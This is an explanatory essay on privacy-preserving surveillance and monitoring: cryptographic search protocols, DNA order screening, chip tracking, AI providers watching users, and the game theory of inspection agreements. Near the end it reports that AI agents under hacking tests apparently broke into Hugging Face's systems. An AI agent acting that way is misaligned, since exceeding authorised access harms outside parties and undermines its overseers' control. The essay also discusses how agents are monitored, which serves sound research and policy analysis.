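The FBI caught one of the robbers known as the High Country Bandits by getting records of the phones that had been near three banks during the robberies. The records covered about 150,000 users. One phone had been near all three banks, and the FBI arrested its owner. The other users had nothing to do with the robberies, but the FBI had obtained their numbers too, and outsiders do not know whether it kept them or passed them to other agencies. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* points out that even a policy of deleting the numbers would require the public to trust every agent to follow it.

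Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a way to find the one phone without exposing the others. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, made it faster and added a second kind of search. Three government agencies take part, which could belong to the three branches of government, and the search works as follows:

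1. A repository holds the phone numbers in a form that each agency has helped to lock, so that nobody can read one without all three agencies' keys. The encryption mixes in a fresh random number every time, so the same phone looks different in each list and nobody can match the lists.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own lock and adds a temporary one that involves no randomness. The locks can come off in any order, so an agency can do this while the other agencies' locks are still in place, and it never sees a phone number.
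3. After all three turns, only the temporary locks remain, and the same phone now looks the same in every list. The agencies compare the lists and count the matches.
4. If there are far more matches than expected, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read the results.
5. Otherwise the agencies use their temporary keys together to unlock the matching entries and no others.

The temporary lock raises a number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime. For a small example, take the prime 23 and let the agencies' secret powers be 3, 5 and 7. Phone 8 becomes 8³ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 6. The second agency turns 6 into 6⁵ = 7,776, which leaves 2, and the third turns 2 into 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. Any other order would also give 13, because the combined power is always 3 × 5 × 7. With four invented phones near each bank, the lists look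 like this:

| Location | Phone numbers | The same list under all three temporary locks |
|---|---|---|
| First bank | 5, 8, 12, 19 | 15, 13, 9, 21 |
| Second bank | 3, 8, 14, 20 | 16, 13, 20, 7 |
| Third bank | 8, 11, 12, 17 | 13, 14, 9, 11 |

The agencies see only the right-hand column. The number 13 is in every list, so they unlock it together and get phone 8. They can also see that 9 appears twice, so they know some phone was near the first and third banks, but not which phone. Anyone could break these locks by trying every power, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

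In a test with 150,000 records, the 2014 version took 116.2 minutes on three computers. The 2016 version took 10.5 minutes because it ran on better machines and processed many records at once. An investigation of this kind takes days, so either version would be fast enough.

The search protects bystanders only if the agencies follow the procedure and at least one refuses to pool its keys with the others for an improper search. Segal and colleagues acknowledge that if all the agencies colluded, the public would be no better protected than it is now. They also note that a rogue agent might alter records to incriminate someone, though they think zero-knowledge proofs could prevent this. The system still collects everyone's records in encrypted form. No single agency can read them, but this offers little protection in a country where one person can give orders to all three agencies.

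They add a legal condition that they call the openness principle. Any procedure that involves private information about people who are not suspects must be public, so that citizens can read and challenge it. Agencies may keep the details of a particular case secret. Their proposal covers records held by businesses such as phone companies, and they do not support back doors into people's devices.

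### Following a suspect's contacts

Agencies also look for a suspect's associates by tracing who has called whom. If everyone has 30 contacts, a search extending three calls from the suspect covers about 27,000 people, nearly all of them innocent. One call to a popular pizza restaurant can connect the suspect to everyone else who has ordered from it.

In the version by Segal and colleagues, a warrant specifies the starting phone, the number of steps and the largest number of contacts a phone can have before the search stops passing through it. The last limit excludes the pizza restaurant's other customers. Each phone company looks up its own customers' contacts and returns them encrypted. The agencies can compare the resulting encrypted list with others, such as a list of phones near a bank, and they decrypt only the numbers that appear on every list. The phone companies learn which of their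 customers' numbers went into the list, so they can act as a further check on how widely the agencies search.

The test used a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users, divided among four simulated phone companies. A search that returned 27,338 locked numbers took 110 seconds, and one that returned 149,535 took 10.4 minutes. The phone companies' computers averaged 58 milliseconds per number, or about 8,700 seconds of processing for the larger search. Without encryption, total processing time never exceeded ten seconds. Encryption therefore multiplied the processing time by hundreds, but the unencrypted search took so little computing that the increase hardly mattered.

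Both searches work well because investigators can say exactly what they are looking for. They have places and times from a series of robberies, or a known suspect to start from. They may have neither when someone is preparing a first attack alone, so success with these protocols is weak evidence that a private search could find such a person.

### Proving that officials followed a secret rule

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, developed a way for officials to show that they are following an approved rule for choosing whom to search or audit while keeping the rule secret. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), which he wrote with colleagues, first explains why ordinary checks are not enough. Testers can try only some of the possible inputs, and a program may behave differently on one they didn't try. Someone with access can rewrite a program's logs. Even expert review can fail, as when unauthorised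 code went unnoticed for years in Juniper's network security products.

Kroll's alternative combines zero-knowledge proofs with commitments. A commitment is a string of characters computed from a document. It reveals nothing about the document, but nobody can later find a different document that fits it. A tax office choosing whom to audit could use the method in this way:

1. Before it sees any tax returns, the office fixes its rule and publishes a commitment to it. A court or inspector reads the rule in private, approves it and confirms that the commitment matches.
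2. For each taxpayer, the office publishes commitments to the data it used and the decision it reached.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the approved rule, applied to that data, gives that decision.
4. Anyone can check the proof. If there is a dispute, a judge can order the office to open the commitments.

If the rule includes a random choice, the office must also commit in advance to the source of the randomness. Otherwise officials could rerun the program until it picked someone they wanted to audit. Kroll and colleagues call the resulting guarantee procedural regularity, meaning that officials apply the same rule to everyone and chose it before they knew whom it would affect.

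This would stop an official from quietly adding a neighbour's name to the list, but not from applying a bad rule that the court had approved. A rule can single out one person without naming her, by giving extra weight to a particular postcode, sex and month of birth, so the public still depends on the judgement of whoever read the rule. *Accountable Algorithms* treats procedural regularity as a baseline requirement.

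Later work tries to prove more. *OATH* (2024) describes proofs that a company's secret model treats different groups fairly by a chosen measure. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes public audits of secret records under secret rules, with officials unable to backdate entries. Proving how a model was trained is harder, and one project summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute had not got beyond logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

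Kroll's approach also conflicts with the openness principle. Segal and colleagues want citizens to be able to read and challenge any procedure that uses innocent people's data, but a proof about a secret rule lets citizens confirm only that officials followed it. Such proofs would be a clear improvement where the rule is secret anyway, but they could give officials an excuse to hide rules they would otherwise have had to publish.

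### Drexler's building blocks

Most of the controls in Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* (2024) are simpler. He wants designers to combine several of them so that protection does not depend on a single technique.

Redaction removes names and other identifying details, and investigators need further permission to restore them. A limit on the number of queries lets an agency pursue some suspects but not follow a whole city. According to McKenzie, immigration agents searched a financial database about a million times a year. At that rate, a limit of 20 queries a day would have left them with a year's allowance that ran out in less than three days. The limit would also have to cover the size of each answer, because a single query could return a million names.

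Query filters block certain questions, such as who attended a political meeting. Time windows open recent records for urgent cases and seal older ones, or they keep details of an operation secret until overseers can examine them safely. To find patterns, an AI system searches the raw data inside a secure environment and reports its findings through a restricted channel. Overseers can withdraw permissions after an abuse and divide the key to a sensitive search among several people so that nobody can run the search alone.

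Drexler says that organisations already use controls of this kind. Health services share records with identifying details removed, and census offices restrict the questions outsiders can ask of their data. He also cites banks that look for fraud and money laundering in anonymised transactions. Banks are a doubtful model, however, because US banks name the customers in the suspicious transaction reports they send to the government.

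### A system for detecting domestic threats

Drexler then sketches how these controls might work together to find people planning hijackings, bombings or biological attacks:

1. AI systems inside a secure boundary have access to rich sources of information.
2. They can follow any clue, but they can report only specific signs of a threat.
3. Human investigators can ask only permitted questions about a particular case.
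4. The system limits the number and scope of these questions.
5. Substantial evidence of a serious threat unlocks more information, much as a subpoena does.
6. Decision-makers receive the relevant findings and may act on them.

Suppose the AI connects an order for laboratory equipment with a rented building and some worrying messages. It reports a possible biological threat under a case number instead of a name. An investigator asks whether the building has a laboratory licence. If it does, and nothing else looks wrong, she closes the case without learning who was involved. If it doesn't, she takes the evidence to several keyholders, who decide whether to reveal the person's name and recent purchases.

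Drexler says such a system would reliably preclude mass surveillance. It might stop officials from browsing through people's lives, but its AI would still analyse everybody's records, which is mass surveillance in the ordinary sense. The AI reads everything, unlike the bank search, in which no person or machine ever reads an innocent phone number. The system therefore has to keep an extremely sensitive collection of data in usable form, and anyone who broke through the boundary or controlled it would have the kind of data a secret police force would want. Drexler warns that a larger system is more complex, has more ways to fail and gives attackers more targets.

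### What good cryptography leaves unprotected

Even a perfectly private calculation gives a wrong answer if the data are wrong. For example, a robber can leave his phone at home or carry someone else's. A digital signature proves that a phone company supplied a record, but not that the owner was carrying the phone. Encryption can make such errors harder to notice, because nobody can check the records for anything odd.

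The tools also work equally well for harmful questions. If an agency replaced the three banks with three opposition rallies, the bank search would identify the most committed protesters while protecting everybody else's privacy. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of someone who trains an algorithm on encrypted data about people's online activity, never sees any individual's records, and uses the results to manipulate those people. Preventing such misuse depends on who controls the rules, which is why the bank search lets any one agency stop the search. Critics go further and argue that privacy technology can make objectionable surveillance look respectable.

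Repeated questions cause another kind of leak. An agency could ask how many of a firm's 50 employees have visited a certain clinic and get the answer 31. It could then ask the same about everyone except Anna and get 30. Both answers are only totals, but together they show that Anna visited the clinic.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to the answers. It requires that for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ in one person, and for any set of possible answers S, the method M satisfies Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. The number ε limits how much an answer can reveal about any one person. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing Anna changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. The ε values of successive answers add up, so after 20 such questions the guarantee allows a factor of about 7.4. The system therefore needs a limit on the total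 ε, and it must stop answering once it reaches that limit.

This works well for health statistics, where nobody needs to know about Anna in particular. It is much less useful for finding a terrorist, because noise that hides every individual hides the terrorist too. Segal and colleagues mention research by Michael Kearns and others that limits this protection to people who are not targets. That avoids hiding the terrorist, but somebody still has to decide who counts as a target.

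### The cost of private computation with large models

In principle, the AI in Drexler's design could work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Researchers have made rapid progress on this, mostly to let customers use an AI service without showing the company their prompts. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, under fully homomorphic encryption. On ordinary processors, it was 49 and 67 times as fast as two systems published in 2025. On a graphics processor (GPU), it needed just under 100 seconds per token (a word or part of a word), so a 300-token answer would take about eight hours.

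Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, used fully homomorphic encryption to process a 128-token text through all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on a single GPU. They believe theirs is the first open-source system to do so, which should make the method easier for others to check and improve.

Smaller models that classify text are closer to what a screening system would need. *MOAI* (2026) reports that BERT, an older model of this type, takes 2.36 minutes of GPU time to process an encrypted text of up to 128 tokens. One GPU could check about 610 short messages a day at that rate, and a billion messages a day would require about 1.6 million GPUs. *EncFormer* (2026) reports that BERT takes about 4.5 milliseconds per text without encryption. EncFormer's own method, which combines homomorphic encryption with multiparty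 computation, is still about 30,000 times slower than that.

Dividing the calculation between two servers is faster, but the servers must not collude. *FuseFSS* (2026) reduced the time for a larger version of BERT by about 26 per cent compared with the previous best system of this kind. Better networks will not remove all of the remaining delay. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that multiparty computation was much slower than ordinary computation even without communication over a network.

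Secure hardware slows a model far less than cryptographic methods do. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) calls the cryptographic methods "far from practical" and cites one that took about eight minutes per token. It also cites a system using secure GPUs that lost less than 20 per cent of its speed with models of up to 175 billion parameters. For now, an AI system that reads a whole population's messages would have to rely on secure hardware or a well-guarded building. People's privacy would therefore depend on chip makers and guards rather than on mathematical guarantees like those of the bank search.

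Faster encryption would still leave the problem of who holds the key. A customer of an encrypted AI service holds the key herself, so only she can read the answer. In a surveillance system the authorities want to read the answer, but anyone with the full key could also decrypt the original data. The designers would have to divide the key among independent bodies, as Segal and colleagues do, and those bodies would have to cooperate to decrypt each report.

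### An analyst that reads everything

Drexler wants the AI to report its results without exposing all the clues behind them, since those clues may include private facts about many innocent people. But an investigator who doesn't see the clues cannot easily tell a good inference from a bad one, and a suspect cannot answer evidence she can't see. If the system reveals the clues, it gives up some of the privacy that justified the design.

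Kroll's proofs could in principle show that the approved model examined authentic data and produced this alarm, but not that the alarm was correct. A model can follow the approved procedure exactly and still mistake a novelist's research for a plot. A judge can read and evaluate a short rule for tax audits, but would have to approve a large language model based on test results, which are weak evidence of how it would handle inputs nobody has tried. People with something to hide would also have a reason to look for wording that the model misclassifies.

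Drexler's stages limit the damage from a mistake. A false alarm about a harmless laboratory might only lead somebody to look up its licence. For this to work, investigators have to treat an alarm as a reason to check rather than as a conclusion, and decide how far to trust it while most of the evidence stays sealed.

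## Watching materials, chips and AI services instead of people

Drexler's AI would read everyone's records to find a few plotters. Christiano also fears lone attackers, but he would rather watch the things they need. If causing a catastrophe requires a scarce ingredient or machine, the authorities can track it without monitoring people's conversations, homes or reading.

His 2018 post divides technology into two classes. "Light" technology is roughly whatever an individual or small group could easily get at the time, and people could go on using it unobserved. "Heavy" technology is nearly everything more advanced, plus a few exceptions such as certain biological materials. People could own heavy technology but would have only monitored access to it, and nobody could use it for mass destruction or to weaken the monitoring.

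An informal 2016 sketch credited to Christiano suggests how this boundary could last as technology improves. The law would require makers to tag every piece of advanced technology, and anything made with a tagged machine would carry a tag too. An attacker would then have to use old tools or reinvent the new ones in secret, which takes more coordination than terrorist groups have managed so far.

The crudest way to do this is to give one agency physical control of all advanced equipment. Owners would tell the agency what to do with their property, and it would comply unless the use was destructive. By the sketch's own account, such an agency would have an objectionable amount of power and add a lot of cost. It would also have to understand the consequences of every instruction. Better-automated bureaucracy might let a democratic process control the agency, and some equipment could be designed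 to be safe without anyone holding it.

Tracking things still creates some records about people. US gun dealers, for example, must keep records of their sales. But each record covers one purchase, and people who never buy a gun do not appear in the records.

### When an input is worth watching

Watching materials, chips and AI services works best when there are few suppliers, dangerous orders look different from harmless ones, and buyers have no substitute. Fissile material meets all three conditions.

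Watching materials and equipment instead of people fails if simple technology is already dangerous enough, as with Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. Ordinary computers are a more realistic problem, because almost any of them can run malicious software. A government that wanted to control cyberweapons by watching equipment would therefore have to watch nearly everyone.

Openly released AI models are another difficult case, because anyone with a copy can make more. Nielsen gives the example of Evo 2, a biology model from the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the model is extremely poor at generating viruses that infect people. But they released it openly, so they can no longer see who uses it or for what, and Nielsen is nearly certain that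 further training could undo the precaution.

If dangerous knowledge spreads in this way, physical inputs matter more, because a person with expert instructions still has to obtain materials. In biology, one such input is made-to-order DNA.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists who need a stretch of DNA can send its sequence, written in the letters A, T, C and G, to a company that makes the molecule and posts it to them. Some laboratories have a benchtop machine that does the same job. A supplier that screens its orders typically works like this:

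1. It checks who the customer is.
2. Software compares the requested sequence with the genomes of dangerous organisms.
3. If the two look alike, an expert decides whether the match is real and whether the customer has a good reason for the order.
4. The supplier fills the order, asks for more information or refuses.

The MIT Media Lab describes two weaknesses in this method of screening DNA orders. Harmless organisms share so much DNA with dangerous ones that the software often flags innocent orders, which experts have to examine one by one. The list of hazards also has to be public, so adding a newly discovered threat would tell attackers about it.

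SecureDNA, a free automated system launched in late 2022, tries to fix both. It looks for short fragments that a biological weapon would need, and for variants that would probably work as well. It can check orders as short as 30 letters. There are about 1.15 billion billion possible sequences of that length, so a random sequence would match a list of a billion fragments only about once in a billion tries. False matches are more likely with real DNA because living things are related, but the designers can leave out fragments that also occur in harmless organisms.

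The system also aims to keep both the orders and the list of hazards secret. Nielsen mentions DNA screening as a use of homomorphic encryption, but SecureDNA relies on a different tool. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), who analysed the system's security, identify it as a distributed oblivious pseudorandom function. This is a way of disguising a piece of data with a secret key that several parties share, without showing them the data. Here is a much simplified version, using remainders after division by 23 as in the search for the bank robber's phone:

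1. The supplier's software turns a fragment of the order into a number, say 4. It raises 4 to a random secret power, say 5, which gives 1,024 and leaves a remainder of 12. It sends the 12 to two keyholders.
2. The keyholders' secret powers are 3 and 4. One returns the remainder of 12³, which is 3, and the other returns the remainder of 12⁴, which is 13.
3. The software multiplies these to get 39, which leaves 16. It then cancels its own random power by raising 16 to the power of 9, which leaves 8.
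4. It sends the 8 to the hazard database, where every entry has the same disguise. If fragment 4 is a hazard, its entry is the remainder of 4⁷, which is also 8, and the database reports a match.

The result is the same because the keyholders' powers add up to 7, though neither knows that total. They see only the 12, which could have come from any fragment. The database receives an 8 that it cannot turn back into DNA, and the supplier never sees the list. The method only has to check whether two disguised values are equal, which is far simpler than running a language model on encrypted text. Sherman and colleagues report that SecureDNA works in near real time.

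SecureDNA hides a customer's DNA order from the screening service, which matters to a drug company that does not want a central body to see all its research. The supplier still sees the order, because it has to make the DNA.

### How much the screening catches

*More Than Just A, T, C, and G*, a forum post about screening, puts the share of synthesis orders that suppliers screen at around 80 per cent. The unscreened fifth probably carries more than a fifth of the danger, because dishonest customers have a reason to seek out suppliers that don't screen. Benchtop synthesis machines widen the gap unless their makers build screening into them.

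AI also makes some hazards harder to recognise. The forum post warns that AI tools can now design proteins unlike any on a list. In a computer-based study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues found that several screening tools missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. After developers updated their software, the tools caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

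If someone splits a dangerous DNA sequence across several orders, a supplier that sees only one of them can miss it. Catching it would require comparing orders from every supplier and benchtop machine, and keeping a lasting record of who had bought what. SecureDNA's designers want any such comparison to protect legitimate customers' privacy, but it would still move the system some way from watching a product towards watching the people who buy it.

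Screening has spread mostly through voluntary action and the terms of research grants. Under a 2024 US framework, federally funded laboratories were to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise it. In the long term, SecureDNA wants the law to require screening of every order. That would close most of the gap in any country that enforced it, but an attacker could still order from a country that did not.

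### Locating chips and checking customers

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train the most capable AI models. Few companies can make these chips, and large orders are easy to recognise, so chips suit Christiano's approach better than most things. Current US proposals, however, are meant to stop advanced American chips from reaching China, which is a narrower purpose than preventing catastrophe.

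Supporters of monitoring chips point to smuggling. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, a congressional committee concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had developed its AI model with Nvidia chips it was not allowed to import. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China.

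The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check whether exported AI chips are still where they should be. This could be inspections, statements by the company that has the chips, or location signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). One way to check a location is to time a chip's reply to a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

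None of these checks needs to reveal what a chip is calculating. An official might learn, for example, that a particular processor was in Malaysia and which company had it. This is much less intrusive than reading a customer's data, but a location check cannot show whether the chip is being used to design weapons or forecast the weather.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. The company's later conduct supports his account. At the end of November 2026, it announced that cloud computing customers outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, a program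 that can show US government auditors where the chips are.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) finds two weaknesses in the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. First, the bill would require only one type of check, and the Commerce Department could choose periodic audits. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Second, the department would have up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the objections rest on the wording of the bill. The department could address both by choosing strong checks and acting early.

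The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months and try to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely in data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule from November had already taken a first step towards blocking Chinese access to clusters large enough to train advanced models.

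Rules about remote access depend on data centres knowing who is renting their chips and roughly how many. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Such a report would identify the customer and give some facts about the training run, but would not need to include the data or the finished model.

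These checks fall on a few hundred or thousand organisations, so ordinary people would hardly notice them. But the checks would do little about someone who downloads an existing model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. They are better suited to watching rival developers than to finding a lone attacker.

### AI companies already watch their users

An AI company that runs its own model is well placed to notice misuse, because every request passes through its computers. Also, few companies have the most capable models. But monitoring an AI service, unlike monitoring chips, means observing what people write.

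Providers generally begin with software that scans conversations for signs of serious misuse. It can block an answer or pass the conversation to an employee, who can warn or ban the user. This catches problems visible in a single conversation, but a company may also want to find patterns across millions of them.

Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this purpose and described it in December 2024. Claude, Anthropic's language model, first extracts the topic and other features of each conversation. Clio groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to omit private details. Clio drops groups that come from too few users, then arranges the rest under broader headings. An analyst can see, without reading the conversations, that many people are asking for help with tax returns, for example.

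In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each conversation might have looked harmless alone, but the accounts used similarly structured prompts.

Clio's protection is weaker than a mathematical guarantee because it depends on a language model recognising private details and leaving them out. Dropping small groups is a more reliable safeguard, but it also hides the lone attacker Christiano worries about. To ban the accounts behind a suspicious group, the company has to identify them, so their owners lose the protection.

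Companies' own reports give some idea of what monitoring catches. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 the company said it had disrupted a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation had about 30 targets and succeeded against a few. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Some users it banned appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies and had asked for help planning tools to monitor social media.

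The companies chose to publish these cases, and outsiders cannot count the misuse that the companies missed. The cases mostly concern organised or repeated activity, some of which had harmed people before the company stopped it. They are good evidence that providers can find some serious misuse, but much weaker evidence that providers could recognise one person preparing a first attack.

### When to call the police

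In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then herself.

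OpenAI refers a user to the police only if there is a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026) reports that the company said it had found no credible or imminent planning by the suspect. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted its investigators after the shootings.

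British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province alleges the company failed to warn the police, and that it apologised but never delivered the safety reforms it promised. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes the provincial attorney general's reaction to an article saying the chatbot vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If that is true, the product failed, in addition to the company's failure to report.

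The software flagged a future killer about eight months before the attack. Whether the police were told then depended on the threshold for reporting. A rule that requires imminent danger will miss people who write about violence long before they act. But a much lower threshold would send the police to novelists, teenagers with morbid interests and people describing their fears. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement causes.

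Nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the killings. The police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded them to look again, or they might have filed it without acting. To judge the threshold fairly, we would also need to know how many other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody.

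One possible improvement is a step between a ban and a call to the police. A ban stops the company from helping that account, but also from noticing if the person's messages there get worse. An independent clinician or threat assessor could review borderline cases without seeing the user's name, and ask for it only if the danger seemed real. This resembles the staged disclosure in Drexler's design, and it would take the decision away from employees with no training in assessing violence.

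OpenAI also distinguishes between danger to others and danger to oneself. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

### Are prompts like private letters?

That reason also applies to monitoring in general. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, failing marriages and political doubts that they might not mention to a friend. They may also write to a chatbot several times a day, so a year of someone's prompts could reveal more than a year of their letters. If it is wrong for the post office to open everyone's mail to find a few criminals, it is hard to see why an AI company should monitor everyone's prompts for the same purpose.

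The comparison is imperfect because the post office can deliver a letter without opening it, but a model has to process a prompt to answer it. Encryption that hides the prompt from the company is still too slow for large models. Some software will therefore read every prompt, and users' privacy depends mainly on what the company keeps, who else can see it and what they may do with it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted much of the objection in September 2025. He wrote that conversations with AI should be protected like those with a doctor or lawyer. He made an exception for the most serious risks, such as threats to someone's life or a massive cyberattack, which automated systems might pass to human reviewers. Professional confidentiality has exceptions too. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take reasonable steps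 to protect the intended victim.

But a therapist hears from a limited number of patients and works under rules that courts and professional bodies enforce, while an AI company has hundreds of millions of users and largely writes its own rules, which it can change. A court can also prevent the company from keeping its promises. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright lawsuit. Short retention periods therefore protect users better than a promise of good behaviour, because they leave the company with less data to hand over.

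The objection is weakest against a narrow check that detects help with weapons of mass destruction and discards everything else, and considerably stronger against a general search for bad behaviour. Providers already look for fraud, spam and violence as well as catastrophic misuse, and there is a sensible reason for each addition.

Monitoring AI services also becomes less useful as open models improve. Someone who runs a model on her own computer has no provider to read her prompts. If open models become nearly as capable as the best commercial ones, the people with the most to hide will have a good alternative, and the companies will mostly be reading everyone else's messages.

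### Monitoring AI agents

AI companies now also have to watch AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human help. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

Watching AI agents raises fewer objections than watching people. A company can record every command an agent gives and halt the agent at any moment, without a warrant or an arrest. Few people would say that a program has a right to privacy while it works on someone else's computers.

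However, an agent that manages a person's email, calendar and bank account handles more private information than she would type into a chatbot, and a complete log of its actions would contain much of it. When the agents belong to the AI company itself, as they did in July, the privacy problem is smaller, but the company has a commercial reason to play down whatever its monitoring finds.

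## Monitoring between rival states and AI developers

An AI company's competitors have more reason than the company itself to look hard for its violations, so rivals who agree on limits could police one another well. But companies and armies are least willing to let in inspectors from a rival.

### Why competitors race, and how detection helps

When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know the answer, because China might carry on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes him to show how contested one-sided restraint is.

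Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each go slowly or race. These invented scores show how good each outcome would be for them, counting both the profits and the risk of a disaster:

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A races** | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

A does better by racing whether B goes slowly (60 instead of 50) or races (10 instead of 0). B is in the same position, so both race and get 10 each, although each would have got 50 if both had gone slowly.

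Now suppose they agree to go slowly and let inspectors check. If the inspectors catch either of them racing, the agreement ends and both race. Undetected cheating gains the cheater g = 60 − 50 = 10. Detected cheating loses it L = 50 − 10 = 40. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pL on average, so keeping the agreement pays when

p > g/(g + L).

Here the threshold is 10/(10 + 40), or 20 per cent. Inspectors who caught only one violation in four could therefore make the agreement worth keeping, even if the only penalty were a return to racing. They would also have repeated chances to catch a long violation. With a 4 per cent chance each month of noticing a secret six-month training run, they would have about a 22 per cent chance of catching it before it ended.

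The threshold rises with the gain from cheating. If secret racing could win a decisive lead worth 360, inspectors would have to catch 90 per cent of violations. False alarms also raise the threshold, because they make honesty worth less. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest party 5 per cent of the time, the threshold in the original example would be 24 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the other side notices a violation in time and responds. NIPP (2026), a US defence think tank, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. If a government responded to only one in four detected violations, inspectors in the example would have to detect 80 per cent of all violations.

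*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a more hopeful possibility, that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. This could be true if whoever raced ahead might lose control of its system. In the table, racing alone might then be worth 45 instead of 60, and neither developer would want to cheat a partner it trusted. But A would still race if it thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that B was racing. Inspections would work by reassuring A, and B would have a reason to welcome them.

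### When inspection helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when doing so would save both sides money. They argue that fear of cheating is only part of the reason, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere. States refuse this access because inspectors would learn other things too, such as how to attack a military base they were searching for banned missiles.

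A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. Suppose inspectors must detect at least 20 per cent of violations to deter cheating, but any inspection that detects more than 15 per cent also exposes weak points in the inspected country's air defences. No level of inspection would then be acceptable to both sides. If better equipment let inspectors detect up to 50 per cent without exposing those weak points, any level between 20 and 50 per cent would be acceptable to both.

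Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model gives a fuller version of the lower limit. In each period, a state that secretly arms pays a cost k and has a probability λ of succeeding, in which case everyone finds out. If it has not yet succeeded, monitors detect the attempt with probability τ. Ignoring the discount on future benefits, monitoring can deter it only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

S is the total benefit the deal creates, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for cheating. The left side is the expected loss of the reward, and the right side is the expected gain from arming.

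If S is 40, G is 100 and k is 2, a state with a 10 per cent chance of success in each period must face at least an 11 per cent chance of detection. If its chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to 31 per cent. Agreements about AI would therefore be harder to monitor if a cheater could make rapid progress.

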